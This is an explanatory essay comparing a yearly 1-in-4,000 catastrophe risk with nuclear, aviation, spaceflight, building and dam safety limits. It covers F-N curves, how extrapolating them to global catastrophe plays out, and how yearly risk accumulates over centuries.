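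The figure of 1 in 10,000 also had a practical justification. In 1981 the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, proposed it so that accidents as serious as Three Mile Island would happen about once in several decades. A fleet of 250 reactors at that level would average one every forty years. Chauncey Starr, whose study of voluntary risks was discussed in the previous section, thought that protecting a company's investment in an expensive plant would often require more safety than protecting the public's health. He proposed an upper limit of 100 micromorts a year for nuclear risk, roughly the level of ordinary risks that people already accept.

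None of these numbers is a legal limit. The earlier drafts had limited the yearly chance of a core melt to 1 in 10,000. In the 1986 statement, the Commission replaced that number with the general aim of reasonable assurance that no American plant would have a severe core damage accident. In 1990 it called 1 in 10,000 "a very useful subsidiary benchmark". NRC staff later wrote that the statement "was not a regulation" but had influenced other decisions. If analysts put a reactor's chance of core damage at 1 in 4,000, the NRC would not automatically close it, but would expect any changes the owner proposed on the basis of risk to lower the estimate or leave it unchanged.

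The goals also limit only the risk of death. A plant could meet them and still have a fair chance of making a region uninhabitable, as long as everyone left in time. NRC staff recognised this gap after Chernobyl in 1986, and the Commission considered it again after Fukushima in 2011 but has never adopted a goal for contaminated land. This omission is probably the biggest weakness of the American scheme, because long-term evacuation was among the worst results of both accidents. The goals leave out sabotage too, because the Commission saw no basis for measuring its probability.

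### The British limits

The British scheme came out of a public inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in Suffolk. In his 1986 report, the inquiry's head, Sir Frank Layfield, said that public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk, and that people had too little information to judge how the government regulated nuclear safety. He asked the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), then the regulator, to publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable. HSE did so in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which it revised in 1992 after an inquiry into a proposed station at Hinkley Point.

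HSE calls a risk "tolerable" when people live with it for the sake of some benefit, but expect somebody to control it and keep trying to reduce it. It calls a risk "acceptable" when people are content to leave it more or less as it is.

HSE set the highest tolerable risk for workers at about a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year. This was the most that any large group of British workers ordinarily faced. Only fishermen and some small groups, such as divers and helicopter pilots, ran higher risks. HSE set the limit for the public ten times lower, at 1 in 10,000 per year from any one large industrial plant, because workers know about the danger and have some choice about it, whereas people who live nearby have little choice. The public limit happened to match the average Briton's yearly risk of dying in a traffic accident at the time.

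HSE considered a yearly risk below 1 in a million "broadly acceptable" and saw no reason to require further improvements that cost money. One in a million was roughly the yearly chance of being electrocuted at home.

Between the limit and 1 in a million, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Since 1949, English courts have taken this to mean that an employer must pay for a safety measure unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to the risk it removes.

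In an invented example, a plant gives each of 1,000 neighbours a 1-in-20,000 chance of death every year. That risk is within the British limit for the public, but over forty years we would expect the plant to kill two of them. A filter that halved the risk would save one life. If a life counts as £2 million, the operator would have to fit the filter if it cost £1 million, and probably if it cost £3 million, but could refuse if it cost £200 million. A plant that meets the British limit therefore still has to look for ways to become safer. The American commission had a similar clause in its 1982 draft goals, but removed it in 1983.

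HSE tightened the scheme slightly for new plants. Michael Barnes, who led the Hinkley Point inquiry, wanted the risk to any member of the public from the new station to be at most 1 in 100,000 a year. HSE adopted this as its benchmark for new nuclear stations and kept 1 in 10,000 as the limit for industry in general. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, now Britain's nuclear regulator, still puts the tolerability of risk "at the heart" of its framework. Designers can aim for a lower risk than the benchmark, and EDF Energy's *Review of PSA Results*, part of the safety case for a newer type of reactor, sets the design targets at the broadly acceptable level.

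In HSE's figures, average radiation doses at nuclear installations gave workers a yearly risk of death of between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 4,000. The higher risk was about the same as in metal manufacturing or mining. Nearly all of the radiation risk was of cancer decades later, so a worker who died from it would lose fewer years of life than one killed in an accident. Barnes had suggested a limit of 1 in 5,000 for the average worker at a plant, which a risk of 1 in 4,000 would have exceeded. HSE preferred to leave the 1-in-5,000 figure as a check for managers, because a company could lower its average just by counting more people who worked away from the radiation.

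### Where 1 in 4,000 falls

| Yearly level | What it measures | The test value is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 million (US goal) | Prompt death of an average person within a mile | 500 times as high |
| 1 in a million (UK, "broadly acceptable") | Death of one person | 250 times as high |
| 1 in 500,000 (US goal) | Cancer death of a person within ten miles | 125 times as high |
| 1 in 100,000 (US benchmark) | Large early release from one reactor | 25 times as high |
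| 1 in 100,000 (UK benchmark, new nuclear stations) | Death of the member of the public most at risk | 25 times as high |
| 1 in 10,000 (US benchmark) | Core damage at one reactor | 2.5 times as high |
| 1 in 10,000 (UK limit, public) | Death of the member of the public most at risk | 2.5 times as high |
| 1 in 1,000 (UK limit, workers) | Death of one worker | a quarter as high |

The American benchmark for core damage is a poor comparison for a catastrophe that kills everyone, since the core damage at Three Mile Island apparently killed nobody. The individual risk goals are a closer comparison because they concern deaths. A 1-in-4,000 chance is 500 times the American goal for prompt deaths.

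The British public limit is a fairer comparison because it and the 1-in-4,000 figure are both chances of death for one person. It is also the most lenient limit HSE would apply to people who haven't chosen a risk, and 1 in 4,000 still exceeds it. The worker limit would allow 1 in 4,000, but most of humanity would be in the position of a plant's neighbours, not its workers. All these individual limits are the same whether a plant has ten neighbours or ten million, so regulators need separate limits for accidents that could kill many people at once.

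### How engineers calculate the chance of a melted core

When the NRC began work on its goals, engineers had only recently learned how to estimate the risk from a whole plant. The first full attempt for American power reactors was the *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, usually called the Rasmussen report after Norman Rasmussen, the MIT nuclear engineer who led it. His team studied two American plants and put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. No large power reactor had yet had such an accident, so the team worked out which failures could lead to a meltdown and combined their probabilities. Engineers now call this method probabilistic risk assessment.

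An invented example shows how it works. A reactor that has shut down still needs cooling because the radioactive material in its fuel keeps producing heat. Suppose the plant loses power from the grid once in twenty years. Two diesel generators should then start automatically, but each fails one time in fifty. If they fail independently, both fail one time in 2,500. The last backup is a pump driven by the reactor's own steam, which fails one time in twenty.

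An event tree lists what can happen next:

| Backup power | Steam-driven pump | Result | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Not needed | The core stays cool | about 1 in 20 |
| Fails | Works | The core stays cool while engineers restore power | about 1 in 53,000 |
| Fails | Fails | The core is damaged | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The last figure is 1/20 × 1/2,500 × 1/20, or one in a million. The risk is this low even though the three pieces of equipment are fairly ordinary and none is especially reliable. A real assessment follows thousands of sequences like this one and adds up the risks of all those that end in core damage.

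In this multiplication, the second number should be the chance that both generators fail given that the grid has failed, and the third should be the chance that the pump fails given that the grid and both generators have failed. We can use the ordinary failure rates only if the failures are independent of each other.

If one in ten generator failures comes from something that stops both machines, such as contaminated fuel, the pair will fail at least once in 500 occasions instead of once in 2,500. The chance of core damage from this sequence then rises at least fivefold, to 1 in 200,000 or more. A flood that cut the grid connection, submerged both generators and disabled the pump would lead to core damage by itself. If such a flood had a yearly chance of 1 in 2,000, the total risk would be about 1 in 2,000, some 500 times the original answer, even though every number in the table was correct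 for the failures it described.

Something close to this happened at Fukushima in March 2011. An earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and the tsunami that followed flooded the generators and electrical equipment. Steam-driven pumps kept two of the reactors cool for more than a day, then failed too.

Regulators had long known that a shared cause can disable both a safety system and its backup. HSE describes a designer who adds a second emergency pump and then finds that both pumps depend on the same electricity supply. Using different kinds of equipment, such as one electric pump and one driven by steam, avoids this problem. HSE also expected a modern plant to withstand any earthquake with a yearly chance of more than 1 in 10,000. It accepted only weaker reliability claims for software than for simpler equipment, because hidden mistakes in a program are hard to rule out by testing.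 In 1992, the lowest claimed failure rate it would accept for a computer that shuts down a reactor was 1 in 10,000, and it required a simpler system as a backup.

People can also defeat several safety systems at once. At Three Mile Island the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. At Chernobyl the staff disabled one safety device after another to run a test. HSE thought good design could keep such factors from raising the chance of a large release more than about tenfold, but it warned readers not to take a figure like 1 in a million literally. Its target for a large release was 1 in 10 million per reactor-year, where reasonably practicable. It said only that the actual chance was "significantly lower" than 1 in 100,000.

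In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the Rasmussen report's method but concluded that the report had greatly understated its uncertainties. The NRC withdrew its support for the report's summary in January 1979, two months before the Three Mile Island accident. The accident embarrassed anyone who had treated meltdowns as practically impossible, but it also supported the report's finding that small leaks and human errors contributed a lot to the risk. It began with a valve that stuck open, and the operators' mistakes made it worse.

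### Five melted cores

Power reactors have now run long enough to compare the predictions roughly with experience. The cores of five large commercial power reactors have melted: Three Mile Island 2 in 1979, Chernobyl 4 in 1986, and Fukushima Daiichi 1, 2 and 3 in 2011. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years in total, equivalent to 400 reactors running for fifty years, so there has been about one core melt per 4,000 reactor-years.

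The match with the test value is a coincidence, and the rate changes a good deal with what we decide to count:

| What is counted | Number | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Melted cores, with four smaller cases added | 9 | 1 in 2,200 |
| Melted cores | 5 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Separate accidents | 3 | 1 in 6,700 |
| Accidents with a large release of radioactive material | 2 | 1 in 10,000 |

The four smaller cases are Fermi 1 in Michigan in 1966, Lucens in Switzerland in 1969, and two at Saint-Laurent in France, in 1969 and 1980. Only part of the fuel melted in each, and Fermi 1 and Lucens were early experimental plants, so there are good reasons to leave these cases out when estimating the risk for ordinary large reactors. Fukushima is harder to count. It adds three cases to an estimate of how often a given reactor melts, but only one to an estimate of how often the industry has a disaster,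 because a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns.

Separate accidents are the better count for testing the 1-in-10,000 benchmark, because the usual statistical test assumes independent events. At exactly that rate, 20,000 reactor-years would produce two accidents on average, and three or more about a third of the time. The record of three accidents is therefore a little worse than the benchmark but doesn't show that the true rate was higher. Rasmussen's rate of 1 in 20,000 fits the record less well, because it would produce one accident on average, and three or more only about 8% of the time. But the record isn't a fair test of his report, since he studied two American plants and the record includes a Soviet design with no full containment. The United States has had one melted core in roughly 5,000 reactor-years, which is too little experience to choose between these rates.

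The record for large releases looks worse. The American benchmarks imply that a containment should fail early in about one in ten core-damage accidents, but two of the three accidents, Chernobyl and Fukushima, released large amounts of radioactive material. Fukushima doesn't exactly fit the American definition of an early release, because much of the material escaped after the evacuation had begun, but the record is still worse than one in ten.

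The industry usually replies that newer plants are safer and that old ones have improved. According to the NRC's history, the estimated risks of new designs are at most a tenth of those for existing reactors. The electricity industry and the manufacturer General Electric adopted a design goal of a 1-in-100,000 chance of core damage. The Commission welcomed the goal in 1990 but declined to make it a requirement.

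If the reply is right, the difference is large. With 400 reactors running, a yearly rate of 1 in 4,000 per reactor means a core melts somewhere about every 10 years. At 1 in 10,000 it happens about every 25 years, and at 1 in 100,000 about every 250.

Experience since Fukushima fits the reply but supports it only weakly. Reactors have run for about 5,500 reactor-years since 2011 without another meltdown, but even at the earlier rate of three accidents in about 14,500 reactor-years, the chance of that was about one in three. The claim that new designs are ten times safer therefore depends mostly on the same kind of calculation as before, though with better data and several decades of lessons from real accidents.

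As with road deaths, the number of meltdowns doesn't show what rate society accepts. American regulators were already aiming for a lower rate than 1 in 4,000 before Chernobyl or Fukushima happened. After Fukushima, Japan shut down all its reactors for a time and Germany sped up its plan to abandon nuclear power. Those countries reacted this strongly to an accident in which radiation killed very few people, if any, in the short term. (The evacuation killed many more.)

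### What the reforms of 2025 and 2026 changed

The rules for new American reactors are changing quickly. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to overhaul its regulations and speed up licensing. The safety goals appear unchanged. As of the NRC's August 2025 history, they had been the same since 1986, and the main reforms after that August mostly concern how a company shows that its reactor is safe enough.

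The first big change was Part 53, a new set of licensing rules for advanced reactors, which the NRC issued in March 2026. The NRC changed its proposal on health objectives before finishing the rule, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*. *Part 53*, by The Breakthrough Institute, a research group that supports nuclear power, says the rule refers to the 0.1% health objectives but doesn't make them binding. The group complains that the rule has no single definition of "safe enough", which leaves applicants unsure what they have to show. Companies may also use methods other than probabilistic risk assessment as long as they examine risk systematically, according to Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026). This flexibility may suit a small, simple reactor, but it could make it harder to compare risks between plants.

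A more disputed proposal, from July 2026, would remove the rule that radiation doses be "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), the American counterpart of ALARP. The executive order had asked the NRC to reconsider both ALARA and the assumption behind it, that any dose of radiation carries some cancer risk in proportion to its size. According to Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026), the NRC kept the assumption because it found no good evidence for a completely safe dose. But it proposed to replace ALARA with a "graded approach" based on the level of risk, and to raise some thresholds for public doses.

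The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the proposal "is not lowering the bar on our safety standards" and that he expected no major changes at existing plants. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, replied that it would expose workers and the public to more radiation to save the industry money. Both are quoted in The Daily Record's *US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation* (2026). Lyman's objection is hard to dismiss if the NRC still believes that every dose adds some risk, because requiring plants to reduce doses below the limit then prevents some cancers. The number depends on how much doses would rise without that requirement. But the proposal deals mainly with radiation doses and doesn't replace the benchmarks for core damage or large releases.

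The NRC has also proposed a 553-page revision of its licensing rules. In October 2026 it finished a rule that lets companies reuse test data from military and Energy Department reactor projects, which it says leaves safety standards unchanged. But a benchmark of 1 in 10,000 is useful only if someone competent checks the calculation, and FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule* reports that the agency has been losing staff unusually fast. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that "the people that we've lost are the very senior, most experienced folks". In November the NRC published a rule that would limit its advisory committee on reactor safety, which drafted the first safety goals in 1980, mostly to the reviews the law requires, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026).

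## How much lower must the chance be when more people could die?

British regulators consider an industrial accident that would kill 50 or more people intolerable if its yearly chance is above 1 in 5,000, so a 1-in-4,000 chance is too high even for 50 deaths. If the limit keeps falling in proportion to the number of deaths, it reaches about 1 in 820 billion a year for 8.2 billion deaths. The steeper kind of limit used in the Netherlands would be much lower still. However, regulators wrote these rules for chemical plants, and it is doubtful whether they make sense for the end of the world.

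Industrial companies also accept a lower chance of an accident when it could do more harm. A former ExxonMobil engineer describes the usual method in *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay published by MIRI, a research group concerned with AI. Companies place each danger on a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against consequence. A well-run refinery might accept roughly a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of killing one worker, but it would not accept the same chance of poisoning nearby cities.

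### Aircraft

Aviation has one of the clearest scales. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), sorts the possible failures of an airliner's systems by how much harm they would do:

| Failure | Effect | Highest permitted chance per flight-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, or a little more work for the crew | about 1 in 1,000 |
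| Major | Much smaller safety margins, and possibly injuries | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Death or serious injury for a small number of people | about 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | about 1 in a billion |

Each step up in severity makes the permitted chance a hundred times smaller. The scale stops at "catastrophic", so the limit is the same for an aircraft with 20 people on board as for one with 500.

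The one-in-a-billion figure dates from the design of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators thought that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight-hours and that faulty systems caused about a tenth of them. They therefore wanted Concorde's systems to cause less than one severe accident in 10 million flight-hours. Adding up the chances of every possible failure was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and allowed each a chance of one in a billion per flight-hour.

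The limit therefore applies to each type of failure separately, so the chances add up across types. An airliner that flies 2,500 hours a year has a 1-in-400,000 yearly chance of each type of catastrophic failure at the permitted rate. If it has 100 possible types, all exactly at the limit, the total is 1 in 4,000 a year, the same as the test value. At that rate, a world fleet of roughly 28,000 such airliners would lose about seven a year to faulty systems alone.

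So the arithmetic behind the aviation rules would allow a yearly 1-in-4,000 chance of a disaster that kills a few hundred people. The actual record is better, and the FAA warns that its figures are not goals for the accident rate. It also wants designs in which no single failure can cause a catastrophe, and it doesn't accept a calculated chance of one in a billion as enough if experience shows that a failure can happen.

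A passenger faces much less risk than an aircraft does, because passengers spend less time in the air. Someone who flies 20 hours a year on an airliner with all 100 failures at the limit would face 2 micromorts a year from those failures.

### Rockets and astronauts

The US regulation *§ 450.101 Safety criteria*, published online in the eCFR, separately limits the risk a commercial space launch poses to each person and to the public as a whole. No member of the public may face more than a 1-in-a-million chance of being killed or seriously injured in a launch. The expected number of these casualties among the whole public must be no more than 1 per 10,000 launches. Under the second limit, a company could accept a 1-in-10,000 chance of an accident that would kill or seriously injure one person, but only a 1-in-a-million chance of one that would do so to a hundred people.

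These limits apply to each launch, so the total risk grows with the number of launches. A hundred launches a year at the limit would add up to 0.01 expected casualties, and a thousand would add up to 0.1. The FAA has suggested an industry-wide annual risk "budget" to a committee of launch companies, but the members didn't agree on it.

A further rule concerns severe accidents. A company can comply by showing that any foreseeable failure would cause no more than 0.001 expected casualties if it happened, however unlikely the failure is. The FAA's SpARC committee objected to this test in its *Launch Reentry License Requirements Improvement Aerospace Rulemaking Committee SpARC450 Recommendation Report*, because spacecraft returning from orbit often have to pass over populated areas. A company can instead rely on the vehicle's record, but that would take about 87,000 flights without a failure,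 and the FAA had licensed only 54 re-entries. The committee has an obvious interest in looser rules, but its complaint about the amount of evidence seems fair.

Astronauts accept much greater risks than the public. NASA's contracts with Boeing and SpaceX limit the chance of losing a crew to 1 in 270. That limit covers a 210-day flight, and the limit for launch and re-entry alone is 1 in 500, according to Aviation Week's *NASA Aiming for Safer Space Taxis With Analytical Risk Assessment*. SpacePolicyOnline's *GAO Again Warns of More Commercial Crew Delays and No ISS Contingency* defines "losing a crew" as the death or permanent disability of at least one member. At the same rate, the risk for a full year in space would be about 1 in 155, which is 26 times the 1-in-4,000 chance.

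Even NASA had no single limit. The review that certified the spacecraft used 1 in 150, and the agency's chief safety officer used 1 in 200. SpaceNews reported that the space shuttle's estimated risk was 1 in 90 when it retired in 2011. Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of moon lander risk* (2026) gives a whole-mission threshold of around 1 in 30 for the first two Artemis landings on the Moon.

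These numbers are calculated in advance and may be wrong. NASA recorded in August 2019 that Boeing's spacecraft met the 1-in-270 requirement, according to GAO, a US government watchdog. The spacecraft had serious problems on its first flight with a crew, in June 2024, and NASA later classified the flight in its most serious accident category. The crew survived, and one bad flight can't disprove an estimate of 1 in 270. But NASA OIG's *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges* concludes that NASA was initially overconfident in Boeing.

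Astronauts come about as close as anyone to being informed volunteers. Doug Hurley, who flew on SpaceX's first crewed mission in 2020, told SpaceNews that the calculated risk was only one of many things he considered, and his crewmate thought they knew more about their spacecraft than any recent crew had. People on the ground get no such briefing, and the launch rules limit each person's risk to 1 in a million from a launch and another 1 in a million from a re-entry. The crew's 1-in-500 risk is a thousand times the total of those two limits, which happens to match Starr's estimate of how much more risk people accept when they choose it.

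### Buildings and dams

The American standard for building design, ASCE 7-22, adjusts its targets for how people use a building and how it would fail. These yearly targets are converted from the figures in *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* and exclude earthquakes, tsunamis and extraordinary events.

| Building | Gradual failure that stays local | Sudden failure that spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Storage shed | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
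| Home or business | 1 in 33,000 | 1 in 1.4 million |
| School or large hall | 1 in 80,000 | 1 in 4 million |
| Hospital | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 10 million |

A 1-in-4,000 yearly chance is twice the target for the mildest failure of a storage shed, and 2,500 times the target for the sudden collapse of a hospital. Even for the same building, the target is stricter for a sudden collapse, presumably because people have no time to leave. European targets are similar, at about 1 in 74,000 for farm buildings that people rarely enter and 1 in 10 million for grandstands and concert halls.

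Guidelines for dams directly account for the number of deaths. Under 2011 guidelines from the US Bureau of Reclamation, which runs large dams in the western states, the case for repairs is stronger if a dam's yearly chance of failing is above 1 in 10,000 or its expected deaths exceed 0.001 a year. A dam with a 1-in-4,000 yearly chance of failing would exceed the first guideline regardless of how many people lived downstream, and would also exceed the second if a failure would kill more than four people. For a dam above a town of 1,000 people who could not escape, the second guideline implies a yearly chance of 1 in a million.

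### How an F-N curve works

An F-N curve puts limits of this kind on a graph. The horizontal axis is a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis is F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the value by ten. Analysts draw the risk from a plant as a curve and the limit as a line. If any part of the curve is above the line, the plant exceeds the limit.

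The limit usually has the form F = C/Nᵃ, which is a straight line on these axes. C sets the line's height, and the slope is −a. With a slope of −1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a tenth as likely. N × F is then constant, so the limit allows the same number of expected deaths from a rare large accident as from a more common small one. The dam guideline of 0.001 deaths a year has this slope, as do the launch rules for total casualties.

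With a slope of −2, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely, so its expected deaths must be ten times lower. Someone who prefers this slope thinks that 100 deaths in one accident are worse than 100 deaths in separate accidents.

The Dutch government adopted the steeper slope for hazardous plants in the 1980s. Its line allowed a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 for accidents with 10 or more deaths, 1 in 10 million for 100 or more and 1 in a billion for 1,000 or more. At 50 deaths the limit was 1 in 2.5 million, 500 times stricter than the British limit. The government later treated the line as a guide that local authorities could exceed if they gave reasons.

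### From 50 deaths to 8.2 billion

The British figure comes from *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, which HSE published in 2001. The document gives only one point, a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of 50 or more deaths, but refers readers to methods for extending it to other numbers of deaths. If F is the chance per year of N or more deaths, a slope of −1 gives F = 0.01/N, because 50 × 1/5,000 is 0.01. A slope of −2 gives F = 0.5/N².

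| Deaths | Yearly limit, slope −1 | Yearly limit, slope −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 500 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 5,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 50 million |
| 10 million | 1 in a billion | 1 in 200 trillion |
| 820 million | 1 in 82 billion | 1 in 1.3 quintillion |
| 8.2 billion | 1 in 820 billion (1.2 × 10⁻¹²) | 1 in 130 quintillion (7 × 10⁻²¹) |

At 50 deaths, the test value of 1 in 4,000 is only 25% above the limit. At 8.2 billion deaths, it is about 200 million times the limit if the slope is −1, and about 34 quadrillion times if the slope is −2. The limit for a slope of −1 is then a yearly chance of 1 in 820 billion. An event with that chance would happen, on average, once every 820 billion years, which is about sixty times the present age of the universe.

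The bottom row is very uncertain because it extends HSE's rule from 50 deaths to 8.2 billion, 164 million times as many. HSE based its figure on Canvey Island, on the Thames, where a group of industrial plants stood close to people's homes. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and after improvements ministers decided that the remaining risk was just tolerable, so the figure rests on a political judgment about one place in England. HSE warned that the figure might not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. It described its criteria as guidelines for use with common sense, and according to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, its policy was not to force companies to reduce risks that were purely societal.

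The extension also produces odd results for individuals. A limit of 1 in 820 billion on killing everyone would make each person's risk 820,000 times lower than the 1 in a million that HSE calls broadly acceptable. This happens because a slope of −1 allows the same 0.01 expected deaths a year whether the danger threatens a village or the whole planet. A plant at the limit that endangers a town of 50,000 people exposes each of them to an average risk of 1 in 5 million. If everyone on Earth had that level of protection, the limit for killing everyone would also be 1 in 5 million, and the test value would be 1,250 times too high rather than 200 million times.

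The natural risk of extinction is also above the extended limit. Salotti's estimate for an extinction-level asteroid impact, 1 in 300 million over a century, is about 1 in 30 billion a year. That is 27 times the limit with a slope of −1, which is 1 in 820 billion a year. No government could get the total risk of extinction below that limit without preventing asteroid impacts, though this is no reason to accept extra dangers from human activity. A limit on a single activity could still be that low, and the physicist Adrian Kent has proposed a very low limit for collider experiments, which a later section discusses.

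### Are large accidents worse than their death tolls?

The best argument for a slope steeper than −1 is that a large accident does damage beyond the number of deaths. A town can cope with ten accidents over several years that each kill ten people, but one that kills a hundred in an afternoon may overwhelm its hospitals and destroy whole families or workplaces. British guidance gives this some weight. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes advice that decisions about which safety measures are worth their cost should reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go".

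In the 1990s, the Dutch engineer Han Vrijling and his colleagues put the argument in mathematical form by proposing a limit on the expected number of deaths plus three standard deviations, so that a danger with a wider spread of possible results would count as worse. If an event has a small chance p of killing N people, the standard deviation of the number of deaths is about N√p. Keeping this below a fixed number S means keeping p below S²/N², which is a slope of −2. The mathematics is correct, but it doesn't show why a wide spread is bad in itself, and the choice of three standard deviations is a judgment.

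The simplest objection to a steeper slope is that it can lead to more deaths. Suppose a government can afford only one of two safety measures. The first would prevent two deaths a year in small accidents, and the second would prevent an average of one death a year in rare large accidents. A regulator who dislikes large accidents enough would choose the second, and on average one more person would die every year. Anyone who defends that choice has to explain what the government gains that justifies the extra deaths.

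Surveys suggest that the public may not want this trade. In a survey about safety on the London Underground, published in 1995, the economists Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes found little sign that people would pay more to prevent deaths in one large accident than to prevent the same number in separate accidents. People did value preventing deaths on the Underground about 50% more than preventing deaths on the roads, but mainly because passengers have less control there.

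Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff argued in 1984 that no simple function of the number of deaths can predict how society reacts to an accident. People also treat an accident as a sign of what may happen next. A train crash that kills many people may change very little if everyone understands how it happened, while a small accident with an unfamiliar technology may lead to years of restrictions. In an example from HSE, four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, and the government introduced licences for companies that run such activities, even though the past risk of death was low.

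The decision analyst Ralph Keeney also pointed out in 1980 that avoiding large accidents conflicts with sharing risk fairly. If a dangerous job is certain to kill a known one of two workers, a fairer arrangement might give each worker an independent 1-in-2 chance of death. The expected number of deaths is still one, but there is now a 1-in-4 chance that both die. Anyone who prefers the fairer arrangement accepts a chance of a larger accident for the sake of fairness, which is the opposite of what a steep slope requires.

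Andrew Evans and Neville Verlander criticised the use of F-N lines of any slope in 1997. A plant fails the test if its curve crosses the line at any point, so the test can reject the safer of two plants. Under the British line with a slope of −1, a plant fails if its only possible accident would kill exactly 50 people and has a yearly chance of 1 in 4,000, which gives 0.0125 expected deaths a year. A second plant, whose curve stays just under the line from one death to 5,000, passes with about 0.09 expected deaths a year. That is seven times as many, and the second plant could kill thousands of people at once. Evans and Verlander preferred to add up all the possible accidents, with extra weight for large ones if society wanted it.

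For ordinary accidents, the case against a slope of −2 seems stronger. But the surveys asked about crashes, and the arguments apply differently when everyone could die. An accident can't serve as a warning if nobody survives. The argument about recovery becomes much stronger, because humanity, unlike a town, has no neighbours to help it after a disaster.

### Limits that nobody could check

The committee of launch companies was complaining about a required failure rate of about 8 in a million. A rate of 1 in 820 billion is much harder to show. By the same method, which requires only even odds of being right, we would need about 570 billion years without a catastrophe. Even showing that a danger is below 1 in 4,000 a year would take almost 2,800 years. Past experience can't establish limits this low, and a company that had to meet one might adjust its assumptions until its estimate was low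 enough.

Such a limit can still be useful. Nobody can prove that a danger is below 1 in 820 billion, but a credible estimate of 1 in 4,000 would exceed that limit even if it were a million times too high. A limit can also influence designs before anyone verifies that they meet it. No manufacturer could test one aircraft for a billion hours, but engineers still build in backups and look for causes that would disable several systems at once to meet the aviation target.

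HSE also believed that society rejects some risks because the consequences are "too extreme, however small the likelihood". On an F-N curve, this limit would be a vertical line at some number of deaths, beyond which no probability is low enough. Read literally, it would forbid any activity with any chance of ending the world, and it is hard to prove that a chance is zero.

The Australian dam guidelines of 2003 set a limit for existing dams that fell in inverse proportion to the number of deaths, from 1 in 1,000 for one death to 1 in 100,000 for a hundred. Above a hundred deaths, the limit stayed at 1 in 100,000 because engineers could not realistically show that a dam was safer than that. This flat limit is flawed because it treats a hundred deaths and a million deaths alike, but a 1-in-4,000 chance is still 25 times higher than it allows.

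## Why does a small yearly chance matter when the loss cannot be undone?

Someone who lives for eighty years under a yearly 1-in-4,000 chance of catastrophe has about a 1-in-50 chance of being alive when it happens. Over a thousand years, the chance that it happens is more than 1 in 5.

Most of the limits in the previous sections apply to one year, one flight or one launch. Regulators can set limits this way because they can tighten them after a bad accident. Nobody could tighten them after a catastrophe that killed everyone, so the chance that it ever happens matters at least as much as the chance that it happens this year.

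If p is the chance of catastrophe in one year, humanity's chance of surviving that year is 1 − p. Surviving two years means surviving the first and then the second, which has a probability of (1 − p)². The chance of surviving n years is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of a catastrophe at some point in those years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Risk analysts call p the hazard rate, the chance that an event happens in one period given that it hasn't happened yet.

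| Time | Total risk at 1 in 4,000 per year | Total risk at 1 in 4,000 per month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.025% | 0.3% |
| 10 years | 0.25% | 3.0% |
| 80 years | 2.0% | 21% |
| 100 years | 2.5% | 26% |
| 1,000 years | 22% | 95% |
| Time until the odds are even | about 2,770 years | about 230 years |

Over short periods, adding up the yearly chances gives nearly the exact answer. At 1 in 4,000 a year, the chances over a hundred years add up to 2.5%, and the exact figure is 2.47%. Over longer periods, adding gives too high a figure because the world can end only once. The yearly chances over 4,000 years add up to 100%, but the true chance is 63%.

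If the same chance applies every month instead of every year, the total over a century is about ten times as high.

### When the formula misleads

Risk accumulates over time only if the danger recurs. The estimate for asteroid 1950 DA, for example, covers only one close approach. If the asteroid misses, that risk is over, so multiplying it by the number of years we wait would be wrong.

The hazard rate may also fall. Suppose it starts at 1 in 4,000 and drops by 1% every year, perhaps because people get better at preventing the catastrophe. The yearly chances then add up to 1/4,000 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + ...), which is 1/4,000 × 100, or 2.5%. The total risk can never exceed 2.5%, whereas at a constant rate catastrophe is eventually certain.

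The rate has to fall fast enough, though. If it were 1 in 4,000 in the first year, 1 in 8,000 in the second, 1 in 12,000 in the third and so on, the yearly chances would still add up without limit. Catastrophe would eventually be certain, although its cumulative chance wouldn't reach 50% until long after the last star had burned out.

The formula can also mislead when the risk in every year depends on the same unknown fact. Suppose a technology is either completely safe or has a 1-in-2,000 yearly chance of killing everyone, and we think the two are equally likely. Our estimate for the first year is then 1 in 4,000. Over a century, the chance of catastrophe is 2.44%, almost exactly what the formula gives. Over 10,000 years, the formula gives 92%, but the true chance is only about 50%, because there is a 50% chance that the technology is safe in every year.

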